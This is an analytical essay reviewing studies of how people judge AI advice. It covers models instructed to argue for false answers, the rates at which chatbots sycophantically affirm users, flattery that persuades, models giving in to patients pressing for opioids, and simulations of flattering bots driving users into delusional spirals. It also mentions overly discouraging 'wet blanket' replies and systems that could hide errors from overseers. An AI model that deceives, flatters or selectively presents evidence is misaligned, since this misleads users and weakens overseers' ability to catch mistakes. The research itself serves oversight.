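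People also seem to trust an AI adviser from the start and lose trust if they find out that it was wrong. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, before it had any track record. A perfect record raised this to 90%, an increase that could be chance, while a mixed record lowered it to 55%.

Even with feedback, people who felt unsure were easy to mislead. In Experiment 1, after an adviser had been wrong four times in a row, participants still switched to its answer in 61% of the final conversations. Some would have switched anyway, because a person with no confidence in either answer will pick the other one half the time. The researchers put this chance rate at $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the person's confidence, which averaged about 40%. The observed 61% is well above the chance rate. The same participants rated the adviser's reliability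 2.5 out of 7, which means many distrusted it and followed it anyway.

The 67% in Experiment 3 comes from final conversations in which the adviser was always wrong, so two-thirds of the participants gave up a correct answer. On average, they had been 95% sure of these answers. Their mistake was reasonable, because feedback had just shown them that two of their four confident answers were wrong and that the adviser had been right all four times. Without feedback, only 38% gave up the correct answer. Feedback therefore protected people from a bad adviser, but it seems to have made them more likely to accept the first error of a good one. Anyone overseeing a system that is right 99% of the time is in much the same position.

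Human advisers gained little from a good record. Jones and colleagues suggest that this was because the advisers often couldn't explain why the right answer was right. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. For example, one adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

### When the truth has an advantage

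In Experiment 1, the adviser won 82% of final conversations when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could be chance. If people could judge an argument on its merits, they should have resisted the false ones, even without a track record to go on.

Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations, drawn from all four experiments, in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record couldn't distort the comparison. The AI persuaded the participant 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. This gap was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

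The fitted acceptance rates can be turned into likelihood ratios.

| Confidence in original answer | True advice accepted | False advice accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.3 |

If the AI is equally likely to be right or wrong when it disagrees with someone, less confident people who switch to its answer will be right about 50% of the time, about what they would get by switching at random. More confident people who switch will be right about 56% of the time, which is only slightly better.

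These results also go against the claim that people mostly err by rejecting good advice. In the pooled conversations, participants rejected 19% of the correct advice and accepted 71% of the incorrect advice. The results for one-line hints fit the claim much better. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, participants without feedback who disagreed with a hint accepted it 25% of the time when it was correct and 32% when it was incorrect. So Mercier may be right about slogans and advertisements, where nobody has to defend what is said, but too optimistic about conversation.

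Conversation did help people tell true answers from false ones. In the same four rounds, they accepted 81% of the true answers that the AI argued for and 48% of the false ones. (One group heard arguments only for true answers and the other only for false ones, so this comparison is less clean than the pooled one.) Strangely, resisting about half of the false arguments didn't make people warier of the adviser, which went on to persuade them in 48% of the final conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

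Part of the truth advantage came from the AI conceding when it argued for false answers. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. Across all the experiments, the models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, and in one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. Without the concessions, the overall advantage in the pooled conversations shrinks from 10 points to 8 and could be due to chance, although the link with confidence remains.

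GPT-5 didn't concede once in 702 conversations, so the protection people get from advisers conceding may already be disappearing. Being right also helped human advisers more than it helped GPT-5. Human advisers won 65% of final conversations when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. They did worst when they had to defend a false answer after getting the question right themselves, winning only 26%. The experiment was too small to establish that being right helps human advisers more, but Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. When a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, being right helped better debaters less.

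### Error, deceit and flattery

Participants could often tell that an adviser was unreliable but not why. In Experiment 1, they rated the likelihood that the unhelpful adviser had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9. The second explanation was true, and the adviser could have answered the questions correctly if asked to.

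These people clearly suspected deceit, so it would be unfair to call them naive. They also had little evidence, since an honest adviser who guessed at random on four two-choice questions would get all four wrong one time in 16. But the distinction between random and deliberate errors matters for oversight. An engineer who thinks a system makes random errors can check a sample of its work, but a system working against her may put its errors where she is least likely to look.

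Jones and colleagues also found that flattery (complimenting the participant's intelligence or reasoning) was the tactic most strongly associated with success. When the AI flattered someone in its opening message, its odds of winning were about 2.5 times higher, which is the difference between winning 70% and about 85% of the time. The researchers accounted for several features of the participant's own first message, including whether it expressed disagreement, so the AI wasn't simply flattering people who already sounded agreeable. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success.

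People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted best. A person one standard deviation above average on this trait was about 4 percentage points less likely to give in. That effect is small compared with the 46-point gap that feedback created between good and bad advisers in Experiment 3. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject initially got more of its questions right, but were no harder to talk out of their answers. This is weak evidence about real experts, since only 3% of the ratings were "advanced".

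### What a defender of vigilance can still say

The experiments removed much of what people rely on to detect bad advice. People judge whether advice is plausible by comparing it with what they already believe, and the researchers chose questions on which those beliefs are unreliable. Even when participants were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. They couldn't look anything up, they earned nothing extra for being right, and in Experiment 1 the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes.

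The design also removed a clue that people normally have. Someone who is usually right can judge an adviser partly by how often it agrees with her. In the first four conversations of these experiments, the participant was right about two of the four questions, and every adviser agreed with her twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, a perfect adviser and a useless one therefore looked the same apart from the quality of their arguments. In an earlier study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people did learn to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. But the advice in that study was a date for a historical event, so people could spot a bad adviser by an implausible date, such as 1450 for the US Constitution, and a two-choice question doesn't allow an answer that far off.

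The students may have been sensible to trust the AI from the start, since they got only half of the questions right and their usual chatbot would probably have done better. The researchers had told this model to deceive people, but nothing would lead an ordinary assistant to do so on a question about canoes. Once participants had feedback, they adjusted within four conversations.

Sperber and colleagues describe courts, peer review and professional qualifications as organised forms of vigilance that can filter information better than people can on their own.

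These are good replies, and they probably succeed in defending vigilance as a theory of how people deal with each other. They are less reassuring about oversight, because many overseers work under similar conditions: they can't easily find the answer themselves, the system is usually right, and they can't see why it recommends what it does. However, all of the results without feedback come from undergraduates at one US university, and five short conversations in a single session may not show how people behave over months of working with the same system. The experiments also didn't test professionals with more time, access to other sources and responsibility for the outcome, who might do better.

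### Where people find out whether advice was right

If people need feedback to judge an adviser, how well they judge depends largely on how often they get it. Jones and colleagues point out that real feedback can be slow, as with financial, dietary or career advice. It can also be hard to interpret, because a business may fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. People may never get feedback on historical, personal and political questions.

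| Advice | How the person finds out | When |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for a program that crashes | Runs the program | Seconds or minutes |
| Directions to an address | Arrives, or doesn't | Minutes or hours |
| Whether it will rain tomorrow | Looks outside | One day |
| Whether a scan shows cancer | Biopsy or follow-up, if the patient has one | Days to years |
| Which applicant to hire | Sees how the new employee does | Months |
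| Which fund to buy | Sees the return, which is partly luck | Years |
| Whether to forgive a friend | Nothing settles it | Never |

Even quick feedback can miss the errors that matter most. An AI system's fix may stop a program from crashing but introduce a security flaw that the tests don't cover. An engineer who sees hundreds of the system's fixes work will come to trust it, with good reason, but she will have learned almost nothing about how often it introduces such flaws.

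Overseers also get lopsided feedback, because what they learn usually depends on what they decide. A manager who follows an AI system's advice to reject an applicant never sees how that applicant would have done. A radiologist who agrees that a scan is clear may not hear about the patient again unless something goes wrong. Approving bad advice can therefore look the same as approving good advice for years, and the overseer's trust in the system grows whether or not the advice was good.

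## What sycophancy is and what it does to the person who is flattered

An overseer who never finds out whether advice was right may judge an AI system by how often it agrees with her. This fails when the system is sycophantic, because it agrees with careful and careless users alike.

### Four kinds of sycophancy

Anthropic describes sycophancy as telling users "what they want to hear, rather than what is true and helpful". Early research mostly measured whether models would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, argue that such tests miss "social sycophancy", in which a system affirms the users themselves, including their actions and self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot answers "You did what's right for you",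 it has flattered the user while contradicting them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, use published tests that cover four kinds of sycophancy.

| Kind | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing opinions | A user calls driverless cars dangerous, and the chatbot drops its balanced view and lists only the dangers | Change the opinion the user states and see whether the answer changes |
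| Inflating praise of work | A dull poem gets a better review when the user claims to have written it | Submit the same work with and without that claim |
| Accepting the framing | A user asks how to handle a lazy colleague, and the chatbot never asks whether the colleague is lazy | Check whether the reply questions the assumption |
| Validating conduct | A user kept someone waiting out of spite, and the chatbot calls it setting a boundary | Tell the story from each side and see whether the chatbot supports both tellers |

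A system can avoid one kind of sycophancy and still show another. A chatbot might review the poem harshly but accept the poet's assumption that editors reject her out of envy. Accepted framing is probably the hardest kind for a user to spot, because every sentence in the reply can be accurate even though the chatbot failed to question the user's assumption.

### Cases that test the definition

Tactful criticism is not sycophantic if the user still understands the problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that might answer a mistaken idea with "Great idea" and then correct it. The compliment was undeserved, but the user still learned what was wrong. Softening becomes sycophancy when it hides how serious the problem is. Telling the café owner with the double-counted revenue to "perhaps revisit the revenue section at some point" would mention the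 problem but give her no reason to hurry.

Changing an answer isn't sycophantic if the user supplied a good reason. Suppose a chatbot calls a dose safe, and a nurse replies that the patient weighs only 40 kilograms. The chatbot should reconsider. It should not reconsider if she says only that she doesn't like the answer. If she says "I'm a nurse", her training is some evidence that she is right, though weaker evidence than the patient's weight. One test in such cases is whether the system would have changed its answer if someone with no stake in the answer had given the same reason.

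A chatbot's agreement can be sycophantic even when the user is right. A chatbot that praises every business plan is correct about the good ones, but its praise doesn't help the user tell them from the bad ones. A tester therefore can't detect this kind of sycophancy from a single reply, and has to see what the chatbot would have told someone who wanted the opposite answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026) give an example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*: if you ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer, then ask whether they are getting shorter, it will probably agree both times.

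### How often AI systems affirm people

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On general advice questions, human respondents endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The 48% is probably a difference in percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%, because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If it is a relative increase, the models' rate was about 58%.

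The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They chose only posts where the vote went against the poster, so the human rate of affirmation was zero. The models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases. Reddit voters may be harsher than most people, but the result also held when the researchers used other human judgments as the baseline.

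A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly took a side, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. A typical model took a side in only 1,432 replies, so it explicitly endorsed about one in ten of all the acts, which is still worrying.

Newer models differ widely in how often they give in to pressure. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models available in October 2025 play an emergency doctor. A simulated patient spent ten exchanges pressing for a scan, antibiotics or opioids that medical guidelines advised against. Two models never gave in, and at least one always did. Seven gave in less than 10% of the time, and six more than half the time. Larger or more recent models were not consistently firmer. The researchers had told all the models to be empathetic, so a model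 can apparently follow that instruction and still refuse.

Some developers have since made progress. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. But in November 2026, Naveed and Fain reported that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on a set of contested questions about language technology. A model that ignored those views would agree about half the time. These tests measure different things, so they can't show which company's models are the least sycophantic.

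### What affirmation does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI system over eight turns. The sycophantic version of the system affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

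All participants then rated, on 7-point scales, how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much a sycophantic reply changed these ratings.

| Participants | Situation | What else varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined | Warm or machine-like style | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
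| 801 | Imagined | Reply supposedly from a person or an AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| 800 | Real, in a live chat | – | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Behaviour changed too. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. One reason may be that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

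Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the AI's competence and integrity 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment the effects were stronger among those who thought the AI was objective.

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, probably because people have firmer views about their own lives than about a story they have just read. No one independently judged who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right, in which case the sycophantic system's affirmation was accurate. The third experiment therefore shows that affirmation influenced people, but not that it misled them.

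A more serious problem is that the comparison replies disapproved of the user. The difference between the two groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and criticism alone might make people feel less in the right. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral version of the AI, using a second AI step to strip out any affirming language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from criticism. The combined effect is still the relevant one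 for someone choosing between an AI that affirms and one that objects, because an overseer who gets only affirmation also misses the criticism.

### Opinions, certainty and self-regard

Flattery also seems to harden political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

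They found that one-sided facts explained why people's views became more extreme and certain, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. If that is right, removing the compliments would make a chatbot less pleasant without making it much less misleading. Facts and evidence also mattered more than psychological techniques in persuasion, and a sycophantic system uses them to argue for what the user already thinks.

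Evidence from longer use is less alarming. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions over three weeks, while a fourth group used no AI. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one didn't make people more certain of their views, less intellectually humble or more likely to rate themselves above average. Its users were more certain than only one other group, the people whose AI challenged them.

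The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. A chatbot has many more facts to select from in a political argument than in a discussion of someone's sleeping habits. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 391 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI gave people 0.39 standard deviations more confidence and clarity about what to do next than a conversation with the neutral one. Flattery may raise confidence for a while without changing a person's general self-image.

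Several studies have found that sycophancy doesn't change opinions, but this is limited evidence that it has no effect, because a chatbot that makes supporters keener and opponents more hostile can leave the average unchanged. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that either adopted their view or stayed balanced, and average opinion didn't shift. A better measure is the share of people who kept their original position or moved further in the same direction, which was 68% to 73% with the agreeable chatbots and 57% to 60% with the balanced ones. In so small a study, a difference of this size could be chance.

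Naveed and Fain similarly found that a chatbot's degree of sycophancy affected how users rated it but not how often they changed their opinions. If flattery does damage, it does so by leaving mistaken people still mistaken and perhaps surer than before, which a count of changed opinions would miss.

### Mistakes that go uncorrected

Bo and colleagues tested sycophancy on a task with right and wrong answers. They asked 24 undergraduates to improve two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, in 10 to 15 minutes per program. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. For both chatbots, another model inferred the student's misconceptions from what they wrote. The researchers told the sycophantic chatbot to go along with these misconceptions, while the other had no such instruction and usually corrected them.

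Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The sample was small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 72 percentage points, but even a 17-point gap would matter.

The students asked both chatbots a similar share of misguided questions and relied on both equally often. With the sycophantic chatbot, however, they spent about 47% of their time following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other. One student asked a mistaken question and got irrelevant code in reply. The student, who said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," took the code as a sign of being on the right track and spent several turns trying to make it run.

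Before and after using each chatbot, students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (sure it was false) to 100 (sure it was true). The less sycophantic chatbot reduced their confidence in false beliefs, while the sycophantic one left it about the same. Neither chatbot had much effect on beliefs that were already correct. This fits the idea that sycophancy harms people mostly by failing to correct them. Even so, one student ignored the less sycophantic chatbot's accurate warning about a flaw in the model, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for giving it.

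The study's design probably exaggerates the danger somewhat. The researchers asked students to write down their own theories before starting, because a request like "tell me what's wrong with the code" gives a sycophantic chatbot nothing to agree with. This suggests that overseers can reduce the risk by asking for the AI's assessment before revealing their own.

### When people notice flattery

People can detect flattery when it is crude. In Carro (2024), *Flattering to Deceive*, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, they gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. Using the chatbot was optional after the first question. Among those given ordinary ChatGPT, 94% used it and followed it throughout, compared with 58% of those given a version that always agreed with them. Carro notes that the agreement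 was highly exaggerated.

Subtler agreement is harder to recognize as flattery. Sun and Wang's experiment gave half of the chatbots a complimentary tone and half a neutral one. When a complimentary chatbot adopted the user's opinion, people found it less authentic than one that stayed balanced (3.55 versus 4.03 on a 7-point scale), and trusted it less as a result. Many complained that it was too agreeable, and one called it a "yes man". When the tone was neutral, the pattern reversed, and people found the agreeing chatbot more authentic than the balanced one (4.09 versus 3.71). One man thought the chatbot agreed because he was "making good points".

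These differences are modest, but Cheng and colleagues similarly found that sycophancy raised trust in the AI's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like. If both results hold up, a developer who tones down the praise in response to complaints about gushing chatbots may produce a system that agrees with users just as much and is more widely trusted.

In the programming experiment, 17 of the 24 students noticed no difference related to sycophancy, and on average they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. Some who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed themselves for asking bad questions. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. An overseer with that impression would discount advice from the chatbot most likely to catch her mistakes.

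*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who became demotivated and doubted their work after discovering that the praise that had made them confident was flattery. Other users welcomed the validation and said it had helped them through a difficult time.

Noticing flattery doesn't necessarily remove its influence. Of the 16 people in Carro's experiment who followed the agreeable chatbot throughout without seeing the correct answers, 15 said it was neither reliable nor accurate. This is understandable, because following a chatbot that always agreed with them generally meant keeping their own first answer, though they then gained nothing from consulting it.

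Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. It had no clear effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right (a drop of 0.08) or on their willingness to repair the conflict.

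The title overstates the contrast. The statistically clear drop of 0.11 is only slightly larger than the drop of 0.08 that wasn't statistically clear, and the data are consistent with a drop of up to 0.19 in feeling in the right. A fairer reading is that the warning had little effect on either measure. People told about the flattery felt just as understood and cared for, and the researchers suspect that sycophancy may work partly through those feelings.

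### Two reasons to check, both weakened

An overseer has two main reasons to check a piece of work. She may doubt the adviser, or she may doubt herself. When the adviser contradicts her, she can't easily dismiss both doubts, because either she or the adviser must be wrong, and she knows which point to check. When the adviser agrees, she can become more confident in both it and herself. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people came away surer that they were right and more trusting of the system that had agreed with them.

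A simple model shows how this can stop a check that would have been worthwhile. Let $p$ be the chance that a piece of work is flawed, $L$ the loss if the flaw gets through, and $c$ the cost of a check that would find it. Checking is worth it when

$$pL > c$$

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that her change to a program has a flaw. A missed flaw would take 10 hours to repair, and a check takes one hour. The expected loss from not checking is two hours, so she should check. Before checking, she asks an AI system, which approves the change. If she thinks it is about five times as likely to approve a sound change as a flawed one, she will lower her estimate to about 5%. The expected loss is now half an hour, so she skips the check. But if the system approves nearly everything she writes, the risk is still close to 20%, and skipping the check takes her about an hour longer on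 average than doing it.

Flattery may also discourage people from asking anyone else. In an experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic AI felt less need to talk it through further than those who used a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic AI also expected that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. After three weeks of conversations, people were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic AI as to those close to them. When 500 other people tried all three styles of AI without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another style to cite useful advice as a reason.

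These were personal problems. A company can require a second reviewer even if the first sees no need for one. Someone asking a chatbot about a symptom or an investment has no such rule, and the friend who might have objected never hears about the plan.

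## Why agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational listener

Two mathematical models from February 2026 suggest that flattery can mislead careful people, not only vain or lazy ones. In both, the user applies Bayes' rule without error and has no emotional stake in being right, yet she can end up nearly certain of something false because she is mistaken about where the chatbot's evidence comes from.

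### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Suppose a teacher suspects that pupils who sit at the back get worse marks. She mentions this to a chatbot that has the class records, and it gives her three back-row pupils with poor marks. The examples are real, but the chatbot picked them because they fit what she said. If she had suspected the front row, it would have found three weak pupils there. If she treats the examples as a random sample of the class, she will become more confident for no good reason.

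Batista and Griffiths model this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. After seeing initial data $d_0$, a user gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h\mid d_0)$. She then states one hypothesis, $h^*$, chosen according to those probabilities, so if she is 70% sure of an idea, she states it 70% of the time. An unbiased chatbot draws the next example, $d_1$, from the world, regardless of $h^*$. A sycophantic chatbot draws an example of the kind she would expect if $h^*$ were true. She can't tell the two chatbots apart, so she updates her beliefs in the same way with both.

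With the unbiased chatbot, the examples gradually favour the true hypothesis, and she eventually becomes nearly certain of it, provided it was among those she considered. With the sycophantic chatbot, her average belief after one more example is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\big]=\sum_{d_1}\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)=p(h\mid d_0)$$

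The fraction is Bayes' rule, and the last sum is how often each example turns up. Because the chatbot bases its examples on the user's own hypotheses, that sum equals the fraction's denominator, and the two cancel. Summing what remains over all possible examples gives $p(h\mid d_0)$, the belief she started with, regardless of the true state of the world.

Suppose hypothesis A predicts that 60% of examples will be red and 40% blue, and hypothesis B predicts the reverse. A user who is 70% sure of A will get a red example from the sycophantic chatbot 54% of the time. Red raises her belief in A to 77.8% and blue lowers it to 60.9%, so her average belief in A stays at 70%, whichever hypothesis is true. An unbiased chatbot would move that average toward the truth, to 71.0% if A were true and 67.6% if B were true. Further unbiased examples would, on average, keep moving her belief in the right direction.

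Individual users' beliefs do change. A red example makes the user more likely to state A next time, which makes another red example more likely, and over many rounds she approaches certainty in either A or B. If 1,000 users each start 70% sure of A, about 700 end up nearly certain of A and 300 nearly certain of B. If B is true, about 700 people are nearly certain of a falsehood, whereas an unbiased chatbot would have led all 1,000 to B.

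The average stays the same only because users sometimes state the hypothesis they think is less likely. If they always stated the one they think is more likely, the average would drift toward it, whether or not it was correct.

### A guessing game with three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of a classic experiment. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 got it right on their first attempt, though 21 eventually did. People tended to propose triples that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers going up by two". The answer was always yes, so they didn't learn that the guess was too narrow.

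In the new version, an AI system chose the triples, so people couldn't mislead themselves with badly chosen tests. The 557 online participants had to discover that all three numbers were even. They started with 2-4-6, and GPT-5.1 then showed them two more triples. After each triple, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100.

| How the AI behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
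|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chose even numbers that broke the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the user's thinking, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% | – |
| Chose even numbers that fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified chatbot, a gap of 23.6 percentage points. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

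The planned comparisons of discovery rates provide weaker evidence. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between users shown triples that fit their guess and those shown triples that broke it (8.4% versus 14.1%). The rate was lower with the unmodified chatbot than with the one that broke guesses (5.9% versus 14.1%), but this difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. The unmodified chatbot and the one that confirmed guesses didn't differ significantly in discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths call the two equivalent, but their standard for equivalent discovery rates was a difference of less than about 12 percentage points, which is loose when both rates are below 10%.

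The effects on confidence are clearer. People became more confident after seeing triples that fit their guesses and much less confident after seeing triples that didn't. The unmodified chatbot raised confidence by 5.4 points, a small but statistically significant increase.

Seven in ten people in the random group still failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell so far that most must have known they hadn't found it. That may be the more useful result for an overseer, who can ask for help if she knows she is unsure. This group also had the most dropouts: 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. Counting that many dropouts as failures would lower the discovery rate to about 25%, still four times the rate among people who used the unmodified chatbot.

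Random triples worked better than triples chosen to prove the user wrong because a random triple can rule out more wrong guesses at once. The triple 2-8-14 breaks "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps", so the user can switch to that guess and carry on. A random triple such as 18-4-10 rules out both.

A confirming example can also look like much stronger evidence than it is. There are 720 ways to arrange three different even numbers up to 20, and only 8 of them go up by two each time. Someone who thought 8-10-12 was a random draw should therefore consider it 90 times more probable under the narrow rule, which allows only those 8, than under a rule that allows all 720. The participants were much less convinced than this, but they had little reason to care about the task, which took about five minutes and paid $1.10.

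### How a conversation can spiral

The other model addresses a more serious problem, which researchers call delusional spiralling, where some people come out of long chatbot conversations dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. They cite almost 300 documented cases, and at least 14 deaths linked to serious ones.

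In their model, a user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Suppose that it is. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user says "safe" or "dangerous", picking each as often as she believes it.
2. The bot privately sees two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. With probability $\pi$, the bot flatters by sending whatever message best supports what she just said, and it may make the message up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
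4. The user updates her belief.

A naive user assumes that $\pi$ is zero. The bot only tries to please her in the current round and has no plan to convince her of anything.

A message pointing to danger is 1.5 times as probable if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe (3/5 ÷ 2/5). It therefore multiplies the odds the listener gives to danger by 1.5, and a message pointing to safety divides them by the same amount. If she starts undecided, receiving 11 more messages pointing to danger than to safety raises her odds to about 86 to 1, or 98.9%, and receiving 12 more raises them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues count a catastrophic spiral when she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of $\pi$.

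Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot. When the bot always flattered, they happened in half of all conversations, because the user's first opinion largely determined her final one. Even a bot that flattered one time in ten produced significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up messages at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the flattering bot at every value of $\pi$ above zero. With these settings, about 23% of users would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds if the bot always sent random messages, less than half the rate for the always-flattering bot. The random bot's errors sometimes cancel out, whereas each of the flattering bot's errors makes the user more likely to say something that prompts another.

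Records of real conversations fit this picture of feedback. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from delusional conversations and found that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fit the data much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user. These records cover only conversations that went badly, so they can't show how often flattery leads to a spiral.

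### Misleading people with true statements

Chandra and colleagues found that preventing the bot from making things up reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. They tested a "factual" bot that could only report one of the two facts it had seen, but still chose the more flattering one. Its spiral rate was again significantly above the impartial bot's, even at $\pi=0.1$.

If the user says "dangerous", the bot can find a true fact pointing to danger unless both facts point to safety, so it sends her such a fact 64% of the time. If she says "safe", it sends her a fact pointing to danger only when both do, which happens 16% of the time. An undecided user whose bot always flatters her therefore sees misleading facts 40% of the time, the same as with an impartial bot. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the true facts she sees support it. Seeing three more misleading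 messages than accurate ones is enough to make her that sure.

The figures below, calculated from these settings, are a naive user's chances of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood if the conversation could go on forever. The simulated rates are the same or lower because the simulations stopped at 100 rounds.

| Share of replies that flatter ($\pi$) | Bot that can invent facts | Bot limited to true facts |
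|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

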